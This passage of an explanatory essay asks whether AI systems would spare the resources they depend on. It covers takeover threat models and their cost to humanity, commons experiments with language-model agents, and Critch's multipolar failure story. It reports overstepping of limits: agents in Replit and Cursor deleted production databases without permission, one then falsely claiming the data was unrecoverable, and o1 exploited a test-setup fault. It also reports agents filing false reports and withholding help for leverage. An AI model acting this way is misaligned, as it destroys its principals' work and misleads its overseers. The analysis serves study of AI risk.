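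Gallow then works out what we should expect a perfectly rational agent to choose if we know nothing about its desires. He represents desires as a score for every way the world could turn out, and draws the scores at random without favouring any outcome in advance. An agent with n options and no tendency towards any of them would choose each with probability 1/n. He counts any higher probability as a bias, however small. For example, an agent that chose one of ten options 12 per cent of the time would be biased towards it, but would still usually choose something else.

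Gallow finds that the agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, avoiding changes to its own desires, and keeping more choices open for later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as survival and resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias against changing desires, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals.

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to explain how an agent could favour later choices without favouring survival. Before each round, the agent can stop and be safe or play on with a one-in-six chance of dying. If there are at most ten rounds, the agent has eleven plans, from stopping at once to playing all ten. If each plan were equally likely to suit its desires, the agent would have a ten-in-eleven chance of playing at least one round, because ten of the plans begin that way.

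However, the same counting can favour power. Suppose learning to make better tools opens up 99 plans, and doing without them leaves only one. If every plan is equally likely to suit the agent, it will learn to make the tools 99 per cent of the time, although no particular plan is likely. Plans with many steps may also leave more to chance, which Gallow's agent tends to avoid. His general results therefore don't settle what it would do in a realistic case. The bias towards keeping choices open for later could favour either preserving the environment or damaging it. Clearing a forest rules out everything the agent might have done with it, but the timber and the land make other things possible.

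In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. He defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including the probability of each. If one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first, though it may not care about the extra options. If the first position is better in every direction, as it might be with more money or energy, the agent is virtually certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get there.

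But most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that in many such cases no general measure of power can predict what the agent will do. He expects the idea to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about anything has every option it could have in any other position.

Even absolute power may not be worth the risk of trying to seize it. Suppose an agent rates its present prospects at u, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If taking control would give it the best outcome and a failed attempt the worst, it should try only if its chance of success is greater than u. It needs a better than 95 per cent chance if its prospects are at 0.95, but only a little over 20 per cent if they are at 0.2. A system that already gets most of what it wants therefore has much less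 reason to try to take control.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an AI could want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. They compare it to countries, which seek power but do not obliterate every competitor, perhaps partly because they care at least a little about people who live elsewhere.

### Would a capable mind have one goal or many?

Gallow and Tarsney both assume an agent that gives every outcome a score and always picks the option with the highest expected score. Heylighen thinks no capable mind could work this way in the real world. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. An agent has to ignore almost everything, and he argues that it needs values to decide what deserves attention. Animals evolved many such values, and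 because these often conflict, each limits how far an animal pursues the others.

He thinks that language models have absorbed a similar mixture of values from human writing. A model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose using human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. And a system that set out to remove every obstacle would have to plan for an endless list of problems, including rust, termites, floods and software bugs.

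Chess does not support this argument well, because chess programs beat the best human players without examining all those sequences. Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that one such program, Stockfish, has no human emotions but fights for every pawn because of how it searches for a win. A system does not need a perfect plan to pursue a single goal very effectively. Having many values does not guarantee restraint, since people have them and have still driven species to extinction. Heylighen accepts that a developer could force a system to maximise one measure, but he expects such a system to be less creative and to exploit loopholes, and thinks it very unlikely to become powerful enough to exterminate humanity.

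Yudkowsky has a more direct answer for minds with many values. If training gives a system a hundred separate values, he thinks that at least one of them will probably have no upper limit, so the system can always do slightly better with more energy. That would be enough to make it want all the energy of the Sun. Suppose each value has a 5 per cent chance of being unlimited, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is unlimited is then

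1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

or more than 99 per cent.

He also argues that companies will not settle for systems that are easily satisfied. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a security test, the software o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a second fault in the test setup, used it to start a new copy of the software, and had that copy print out the secret o1 was looking for. The model was impressively persistent, but its task had a clear end, so the example is much weaker evidence that a system would go on collecting energy for ever.

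### What is Earth's sunlight worth?

Some people expect superintelligent systems to leave the Earth alone because the Solar System has so much else to offer. To test this, Yudkowsky imagines a system that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep the Earth in daylight, it would have to leave a gap. The Earth blocks a disc of light of radius R, and at the Earth's distance D the Sun's light has spread over a whole sphere, so the Earth's share is

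πR²/(4πD²) = R²/(4D²)

With R at 6,370 kilometres and D at 150 million kilometres, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 parts in ten billion.

The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but he won't do so merely because he can. Yudkowsky reasons the same way about the Earth, concluding that the system gains at least a little by closing the gap unless it cares about something that needs the sunlight.

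The share given up by leaving the Earth alone is this small only if the system can use the rest of the Sun's output. A system whose industry was still entirely on Earth would be giving up most of what it could reach. Growing from using as much energy as the Earth receives to using the Sun's whole output takes 31 doublings, or 31 years for an industry that doubles every year. The system would therefore give up the largest share at the beginning, when it was also most likely to depend on people.

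Keeping people alive would require an AI system to give up much less energy than leaving the whole planet in daylight would. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if food production wasted 99 per cent of its energy, people would need about one part in 2,000. A system with a weak preference for keeping people alive could feed them from indoor farms and take the rest of the light, which would kill the forests.

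### Could people pay for the sunlight?

People might hope to buy their sunlight by working for the system. They would be worse than machines at every job, but economists have known for two centuries that trade can still benefit both sides in such a case. This is the law of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries:

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
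|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but both countries still gain from trade. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia has to work for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it works for only 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

But the law compares only trading with not trading, and does not cover the possibility that Freedonia takes Sylvania's land. Suppose the people on a piece of land produce goods worth 10 a year to the system and need goods worth 4 to live, so trading with them brings in 6. If machines on the same land could produce 100, the system would do better to take it, unless taking and holding the land cost more than 94 a year.

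Yudkowsky notes that Europeans who reached America often found the land more valuable than trade with the people who lived there, and that when cars replaced horses, many horses were no longer worth the price of their hay. Nate Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses are still around today because some people enjoy having them.

### The cost of waiting

In the same post, Soares argues that a completely indifferent system would kill everyone, because it could take the energy in living things as well as the Sun's. The extra energy might let it launch spacecraft sooner and reach galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

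Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment that Soares should put numbers on this. He guesses that killing people would gain a system between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources available to it. He is more worried that a system developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill a lot of people as a side effect. He thinks keeping the Earth liveable would probably delay the system by closer to a month than a year, though people who expect much faster progress might say hours or days.

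How much a month matters depends on how heavily the system discounts the future. Suppose that waiting postpones everything it will ever gain by t years, and that its yearly discount rate from impatience and the risk of shutdown is d. The share of the total value that it loses is

1 − 1/(1 + d)ᵗ

The return on new factories does not belong in d here. Waiting moves the whole course of the industry's growth back by a month, so fast growth alone does not make the delay expensive. The table compares this loss with the cost of giving up the Earth's sunlight permanently:

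| What the system does | Loss at d = 1% | Loss at d = 10% | Loss at d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the Earth its sunlight | 0.000000045% | 0.000000045% | 0.000000045% |
| Waits a day | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Waits a month | 0.08% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Waits a year | 1.0% | 9.1% | 33% |

Even if d is 1 per cent, the loss from a month's delay is about 1.8 million times the loss of the sunlight. The two losses are equal only if d is about half a millionth of one per cent. Christiano calls the loss from a month's delay minuscule because he is considering the resources that remain available in the long run. A system that planned over ten billion years and cared equally about all of them would lose only about one part in a hundred billion by waiting a month. But a system that expected people to shut it down within a year or two would lose several per cent, and would need a much stronger reason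 to wait.

Soares thinks the system would have another reason to act against people: they might build a second superintelligence that could challenge it, and getting rid of them would be easier than guarding against everything they might create. Christiano agrees that a weak system might reason this way, but says a very powerful one could make itself almost completely safe with less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter argued that even several superintelligent guards for every person would not use much energy compared with the person's own body. As with sunlight, restraint requires a large sacrifice while a system is still struggling for control, but little once it has won.

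Because of these costs, Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50 per cent. He thinks the most likely cause is a conflict between powerful AI systems, in which a few days' delay could decide the outcome. A weak system might also kill people while taking over, or an impatient one might kill them rather than wait. He considers all of these more likely than killing for resources by a system that simply does not care about people.

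### How weak a motive would be enough?

If restraint takes a billionth of a system's resources or less, a very slight preference for it can be enough. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on honouring gods they doubt exist. He thinks an AI could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it, since its preferences would probably be messy and it would have dealt with people from the beginning. He also suggests that a system might spare people in case someone more powerful rewarded it, an argument Soares finds unconvincing.

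Yudkowsky warns against assuming that the money will go to the right cause just because the cause is cheap. If Arnault spent his fortune on random $77 purchases, he would run out after about two billion of them. There are vastly more things than that to buy, so he would almost certainly never pay for the one you had in mind.

The two disagree mainly about whether an AI's values would be any more likely than random ones to favour life on Earth. In the earlier example of a system with a hundred independent values, if each has a 1 per cent chance of favouring a living planet, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, that falls to 0.01 per cent. Heylighen's account of how language models absorb human values supports a higher chance for each value. Nobody has measured that chance, or shown that such values would survive as a system became much more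 capable.

A system that valued life might still replace the life that exists now, as in the earlier example of the rainforest and the algae. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like people, but expects it might build an improved imitation instead of keeping the originals. He compares this to conservationists who preserve nature but redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer. A small preference can also work against living things. Christiano imagines a system that particularly wants to turn the Earth into a giant data centre. Even a mild wish to do this would be enough for the system to act if none of its other values opposed it.

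If a patient AI system had access to the rest of the Sun's energy, even a very slight preference for keeping the Earth's forests in sunlight could be enough to save them. Without any such preference or any use for the forests, the system would gain by taking the Earth's sunlight too.

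## Check who else draws on the same resource

The forest owner in Colin Clark's model can leave a tree standing and expect to find it there next year. An AI system that shares a resource can't count on this, because someone else may take whatever it leaves. For example, several companies' data centres may draw cooling water from one river, and all industry on Earth releases its waste heat into the same atmosphere. Both are common-pool resources, meaning that many users can draw on them and each user leaves less for the others. Users may together ruin such a resource even if each has good reason to preserve it.

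### The fishing game

Researchers often study this problem with a game about a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, five players simultaneously decide how much to catch. If fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the stock collapses permanently. Otherwise, it doubles, up to 100 tonnes.

If each user takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and double to 100, so the five can carry on indefinitely. Over 12 months, each of them catches 120 tonnes. Now suppose one user takes 20 tonnes a month and the others keep to 10:

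| Month | Stock at the start | Amount the users want | Amount left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

If in the third month each user gets the same fraction of what they asked for, the greedy user ends up with 53 tonnes and each of the others with 27. Even the greedy user gets less than half as much as under restraint. Taking just one tonne too many each month would still empty the lake in the sixth month, because the shortfall more than doubles every month.

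A greedy user can benefit if the others take less to compensate. If they cut their catch to 5 tonnes each from the second month on, the stock stays at 80, and the greedy user catches 240 tonnes over the year.

### Two outcomes that confirm themselves

Suppose each user expects the other four to ask for all the fish in the lake at once. A user who asks for only 10 tonnes will get 2.4, while one who also asks for everything will get 20. The fish will be gone either way, so all five ask for everything and empty the lake in the first month, as they expected.

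If everyone expects restraint, that expectation can confirm itself too. Let c be a user's monthly catch under restraint and G the catch from suddenly asking for the whole lake while the others hold back. With an effective discount rate of δ a month, restraint is better if the later catches are worth more than the immediate gain:

c/δ > G − c, or δ < c/(G − c)

The more users there are, the more patient each of them has to be:

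| Number of users | Monthly catch under restraint (tonnes) | Catch from grabbing everything (tonnes) | Restraint is better if δ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 100% a month |
| 2 | 25 | 80 | 45% a month |
| 5 | 10 | 71 | 16% a month |
| 50 | 1 | 67 | 1.5% a month |

In Clark's model, a single owner conserves the fish as long as the discount rate δ is below their growth rate. If 50 users share the fish, each gains so little from restraint that taking the fish now is worthwhile even at a much lower discount rate.

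The calculation also assumes that nobody knows when the fishing will end. If everyone knows that month 12 is the last, nobody has a reason to leave any fish in the water that month. In month 11, a tonne left in the water becomes two, but each user can expect only a fifth of that, or 0.4 tonnes, so each does better by taking the tonne now. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Five perfectly rational and selfish users would therefore empty the lake in month 1, although all of them would have preferred a year of restraint.

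### Agreements, monitoring and penalties

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this kind of ruin famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities can preserve shared resources by watching one another, punishing repeated offences more severely and making rules at several levels (summarized in *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026).

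An agreement sets how much each user may take and lets users know which outcome to expect, but by itself it doesn't change what anyone gains by cheating. Monitoring lets users restrain themselves only if others do, so a cheat can no longer count on their restraint. A large enough penalty makes cheating a loss on average, which deters even a user who cares nothing about next month. For example, a user who takes 20 tonnes instead of 10 gains 10, so if inspectors catch half of all cheats, the fine must be worth more than 20 tonnes.

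Agents can also misuse penalties against each other. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let language-model agents report one another for breaking rules, and removed any agent that was reported. Half of the agents were versions of Qwen3-Next that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, which made them more likely to misbehave in general. When these agents competed to market products or run chatbots, they filed so many false reports that the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

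In a shared fishery, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. An agent competing for customers gains when any rival is removed, but in a fishery it gains most when those who overfish are removed. Depending on a shared resource can therefore give even a badly behaved system a reason to report others honestly. But agents told simply to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishery too. Ye and Steinhardt got better results by tracking how reliable each agent had been and increasing the penalties for repeated false reports.

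### The first experiments with language models

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) turned the fishing game into GovSim, a test for language models. Five copies of a model chose their catches in private, saw what everyone had taken and then talked. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, used the same arithmetic. The researchers tested 15 models, with five runs of each version.

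The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53 per cent of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent, while small models such as Llama 3 8B never got past the first month. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21 per cent. Piatti and colleagues also had some agents consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, and these groups lasted significantly longer.

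A greedy newcomer then joined groups of four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to settle on a sustainable catch. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In some runs, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

These models are now old, and their failures may have come more from poor planning than from conflicting interests. Research from 2026 gives a better idea of what newer models do.

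### Four users and one energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave the agents a resource much closer to one that AI systems need. Four copies of a model acted as households that produce and use electricity. Each had 7.25 kilowatt-hours to spare by day and needed 10 at night, so the four together were 11 short. They could make up the difference from a shared reserve, which held up to 60 kilowatt-hours and started half full, the level at which it refilled fastest.

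The researchers changed how fast the reserve could refill and kept the households' needs the same. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 in 180 runs of 24 rounds, ten for each model in each condition. The table gives the average shortfall below the half-full level:

| Most the reserve could refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
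| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

All three models preserved the reserve as long as it could refill as fast as they needed. Once it couldn't, they kept drawing and ran it down. In the bottom row of the table, the agents practically emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs, usually between rounds 14 and 20. An empty reserve no longer refilled by itself, so drawing it down protected the agents' supply in the early rounds but reduced it later, and most of the power shortages came in the second half of the run.

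They could have avoided this. Even in the scarcest condition, they were only 1.83 kilowatt-hours a round over the limit, so each household could have closed the gap by cutting its night-time use by less than 5 per cent. The researchers calculated a plan that preserved the reserve under the same rules.

They also calculated what four purely selfish households would do. If each round's service counted for 95 per cent as much as the previous round's, the households preserved the reserve. At 90 per cent, they drained it. The models' results resembled those for 90 to 92 per cent, which corresponds to a δ of about 9 to 11 per cent a round. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the damage. The agents behaved as if they were impatient, although they had been told to maintain their supply for as long as the run lasted and warned that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity.

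Impatience may not be the cause. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve refilled, or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same pattern. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see what the others had taken. They could also buy power from the public grid when the reserve ran out, so they faced worse service rather than a shutdown. An agent that would stop running for good might be more careful, but nobody has tested that in this setting.

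### Letting the agents make laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared the fishing lake and could also govern themselves. They proposed laws as short computer programs, tested them, voted on them and were bound by those that passed. A law could limit catches, fine offenders, move fish between accounts or expel a member. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a month and dropped out permanently if it fell short.

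Rehm tested eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral Small 4 and Large 3. Each played five runs in each condition, which makes 40 runs per condition. A group succeeded if it lasted 12 months and nobody starved:

| Condition | Without self-government | With self-government |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty: the lake can yield 50 a month and the group needs 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
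| Strain: the yield falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity: the yield falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-government raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful. This result is suggestive at best, because it lost statistical significance once Rehm corrected for running six such tests. When the lake could not feed everyone, self-government made almost no difference.

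A yield of 28 is exactly enough for four agents, so the group could survive by expelling one member early. The agents often proposed this but almost never passed it. Across all conditions, laws whose preview named the agent to be expelled passed 1.6 per cent of the time. Rehm then had the models vote repeatedly on a single law from one of the runs. It passed 8 per cent of the time if the preview named the victim and 55 per cent if the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Most of those voting on the delayed version described the expulsion in their own words, so they had not simply missed it.

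When the group started with a treasury of 100 units, its success rate under fatal scarcity rose to 27.5 per cent, and all five members survived in ten of the 11 successful runs. The success rate was only 15 per cent when a single agent could pass laws without a vote. Even if rules stop users from taking more than a resource can supply, there may not be enough for everyone.

### Does stronger reasoning help?

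In Rehm's experiment, letting the models reason at length before they proposed laws and voted raised the success rate under fatal scarcity from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. The models also wrote and passed more laws to expel members. Every successful group got smaller, so the lake was preserved for only some of those who had depended on it.

In the energy experiment, extra reasoning helped only Gemini, whose average shortfall fell from 46 to 10 per cent. The results for GPT and Grok did not change significantly. All three models still let the reserve fall below half full.

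Other work suggests that ability can also help an agent exploit the others. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help one another without losing anything themselves, but OpenAI's o3 often withheld help to gain leverage. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated about five times as much with generous partners as with partners who exploited them. An agent that reasons this way would help preserve a lake if the other users showed restraint, but would help empty it if they were greedy.

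*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or age. If this holds for shared resources, how a developer trains a model matters more than how clever the model is.

Unequal power between agents also affects whether a shared resource lasts. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested 11 models in groups of four, with five runs of each game. When all four agents had equal power, GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o preserved the resource in every run. Conservation was easier here than in GovSim because the rules also paid each agent a quarter of whatever was left. In two other games, one agent chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. When that agent could take only as much as anyone else, GPT-5 groups preserved the resource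 in every run. When it could take everything, no GPT-5 group did, and the resource lasted about four rounds on average. GPT-4o, an older and less capable model, preserved the resource in all five runs of both games.

### Cooperation out of habit

Some models cooperate even when it makes no sense. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a disaster-prevention fund over ten rounds. If the fund falls short of 120 units, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

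Suppose the risk p is 80 per cent. If everyone contributes 20, each player keeps 20. If one player gives nothing while the others give 20 each, the fund misses its target and that player expects to keep only 0.2 × 40 = 8. If nobody else contributes, a player who gives 20 expects to keep 4, while one who gives nothing expects to keep 8. Each player therefore does best by doing what the others do, as in the fishing game. Huynh and colleagues proved that an equilibrium in which selfish players meet the target exists only if p is at least 50 per cent, while the equilibrium in which nobody pays exists for any p below 100 per cent.

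GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were tested in 3,950 games. Four of the five models contributed about an equal share whenever there was any risk, and four contributed even when there was none. Several could correctly identify which choice had the higher payoff at a given risk, but still contributed about the same amount.

This habit is good for the group but fragile. In groups that mixed two models, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round often caused the whole group to miss the target. The habit might also disappear if companies keep whichever model earns the most. Within a group, the agent that contributes least always earns the most, and Huynh and colleagues found that copying the top earners in a population of six favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, the same process favoured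 a model that contributed exactly its share when the risk was moderate or high. The effect of competition therefore depends on whether users compare themselves with their own group or with a wider population.

### When the users are copies of one another

AI systems have one possible advantage over people who share a lake. If all the users run the same program, each can reason that the others will decide as it does. Restraint is then clearly the better choice, because it brings 120 tonnes while taking everything brings only 20.

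*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) presents a learning method based on this idea. Its agents were simple learning programs, not language models, and each updated its estimates only after a round in which every agent had done the same thing. An agent therefore never learned how well it could do by exploiting the others. Groups of up to 200 such agents preserved the GovSim fishery and caught equal amounts, while agents using standard methods did worse. The method remains vulnerable to any user of the resource who doesn't follow it.

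Identical language models do not automatically cooperate. The four users of the energy reserve were copies of one another, and they drained it. Copies can also fail because they are too alike. If each predicts that the others will hold back, all may take more. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had agents in GovSim work out how to divide the resource from roles that everyone could see, without communicating. Their total catch was 400, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict one another.

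### How far the games carry over

Most of the 2026 experiments used small or inexpensive models, so they are weak evidence about the most capable models. Many of the samples are also tiny. A group that survives 45 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of failing five times in a row, so Borah's result for GPT-5 with an all-powerful agent doesn't prove that survival is impossible.

Instructions can also change the results. In Rehm's experiment under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own expulsion 91 per cent of the time when given a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5 per cent when given one about self-interest. AI agents in real use will have different instructions and training from those in the games, so they may behave very differently.

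The games are easier than real life in one way, because users learn how fast the resource recovers and usually how much of it is left. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* that language-model agents sharing a biosphere in a game used up less of it when they could see its current level and remember whether their neighbours had kept their word. The games are harder in other ways, because most don't let users buy out the others, sue them, divide up the resource or find a substitute, as a company can in real life.

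The structure of the problem probably carries over best. An AI system that depends on a river has reason to spare it only if enough of the other users are likely to do so too. Its intelligence might help it negotiate and monitor an agreement, but it can't replace the other users' cooperation.

### Companies that use up what people need

In the fishing game, the users at least suffer when the fish run out. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a worse case in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, software becomes able to do most of a manager's job. Nearly all companies adopt it, because those that don't fall behind. The automated companies then trade mainly with one another, and together they can soon mine, build and manufacture without human workers.

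People are pleased at first, because goods are plentiful and cheap. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and in one version of the story, countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend too much on the companies to stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, which people need but machines don't, until people can no longer survive.

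Nobody in the story sets out to kill anyone, and no single company is to blame. Critch tells it in several versions, in which different jobs become automated first, to argue that the ending does not depend on who takes which step. He thinks competition to produce more would push every version toward the same ending, and that making one company's AI safer might not be enough to prevent it.

Some of the details are doubtful. Oxygen, for example, would be very hard to use up, though farmland and fresh water are much easier to lose. The companies have no reason of their own to save farmland, because their machines don't need food, so the dependence argument would not protect it even if a single company owned all of it.

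### Would well-behaved companies let this happen?

Paul Christiano objected that the story doesn't explain why the companies would treat their own shareholders so badly. Shareholders need food and oxygen, so if either ran desperately short, an AI that faithfully served them would put as much effort into securing it as it put into building factories. It would also warn the board long before that point. Christiano concluded that the AI systems in the story do not do what their owners want, which is the ordinary problem of making a single system safe.

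Critch answered that an AI can serve its board well and still end up in a bad situation. Suppose the board stops checking the AI's decisions because the checks make the company slower than its rivals. The AI may warn that this will make its decisions worse, and the board may tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all the others to slow down, but they fail to agree. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners content day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of an unsafe one.

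A simple example supports part of Critch's view and part of Christiano's. Imagine 100 companies, each run by an AI that cares only about its own shareholders. Each company can raise its profits by 10 by overusing a shared source of water. This does 50 worth of harm, spread evenly over the shareholders of all 100 companies, so each company's own shareholders bear only 0.5 of it. Every AI therefore overuses the water, and each group of shareholders gains 10 but loses 50. As Critch says, serving one's own shareholders faithfully is not enough to prevent the damage. But an agreement to stop would be worth 40 to each group, so the AIs would have a strong reason to seek one, as Christiano would expect. Critch's story holds only if they fail to reach one despite being excellent negotiators in everything else.

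They might fail if companies that ignored human needs grew so fast that the others could not afford to wait for an agreement. Christiano thinks this advantage would be small. He imagines an economy in which companies reinvest 99 per cent of their income on average, while one company reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on what people need. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, that company's share of the economy changes by a factor of

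10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. It loses about a third of its share, which is even less than Christiano's own rough estimate of a half. But the result depends heavily on how much people's needs cost. A company that had to spend half its income on them would keep only about 1 per cent of its original share.

Another commenter argued that the United States, China and a few other powers could force companies to slow down, and that there are few enough of these governments to reach an agreement. Truthful AI advisers, the commenter added, would warn leaders that everyone was going to die, the leaders included. Critch worried that the change would come in steps too small to prompt any of these governments to call for talks. He put the chance that competing societies would gradually give up control of their technology in this way until humanity died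 out at 10 per cent or more this century, compared with about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single system.

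## Ask whether the system would see the damage coming

An AI adviser can warn its owners only about harm it foresees. The same limit applies to harm that would fall on the AI itself, which is why the fourth premise of the dependence argument is that the system knows what it needs and can act on that knowledge. Many living things depend on surroundings they know nothing about, and some destroy those surroundings.

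### Bacteria that kill themselves with acid

Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018), in *Ecological suicide in microbes*, grew a soil bacterium called Paenibacillus in a liquid containing 1 per cent glucose. As the bacteria fed, they released acids that lowered the liquid's pH from a neutral 7 to about 4. This made the liquid about a thousand times more acidic, which was too acidic for the bacteria to survive. The population switched abruptly from growing to dying, and after 24 hours the researchers found no living cells.

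They confirmed the cause by adding more buffer, a substance that resists changes in acidity. A little more slowed the deaths, and ten times the original amount prevented them. With an amount in between, populations that started out dense died within a day, while those that started out sparse survived.

Anything that held back growth could also save the population. The bacteria survived if they had less sugar, or if the researchers added moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt, which people normally use to kill bacteria or stop them growing.

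Other species did this too. The researchers screened 119 types of soil bacteria and tested 21 that strongly changed the acidity of their surroundings. Five died out with little buffer but grew with more. Another of the 21 did better when its surroundings changed. A companion study, *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, found one species that died out because it made its surroundings too alkaline, and another that made the same change and thrived on it.

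Ratzke and colleagues suspect that evolution allows this because a bacterium that uses sugar quickly outgrows its slower neighbours, even if they all die in the end. If so, the bacteria face the same problem as the users of the fishing lake, and foresight alone might not save them. But an early warning can help. Some Burkholderia bacteria use chemical signals to sense how crowded they are, and change how they feed before their surroundings become deadly. Mutants that can't sense crowding can wipe themselves out.

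Bacteria can't plan, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often an AI would make such a mistake. But it shows that needing something doesn't always keep an organism from damaging it.

### Agents that deleted what they were working on

AI agents can read the instructions, run tests and ask questions before they act. Some have still destroyed the systems they were working on.

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit that writes software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, and had run commands without permission. It also told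 him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

The agent did not need the database to run, but the software it was working on did. The agent probably deleted the database because it misunderstood the empty results, and it was able to do so because it had excessive permissions and the freeze did not technically block it. Replit's chief executive said the company had since begun automatically separating test databases from live ones. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, because a language model produces such an account after the event, and this account was wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

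PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, suffered a similar loss in April 2026. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it found mismatched login details. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, the agent found an unrestricted access token stored elsewhere and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live database and its backups.

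Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging area, a copy of the system used for testing, and had not checked. Business Today reports that the agent misread an instruction to clean up unused resources, but according to the agent's explanation, nobody asked it to delete anything. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that the systems were down for more than 30 hours, and Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later. The agent could run without the database, but deleting the volume to fix the login problem caused a far bigger problem for PocketOS.

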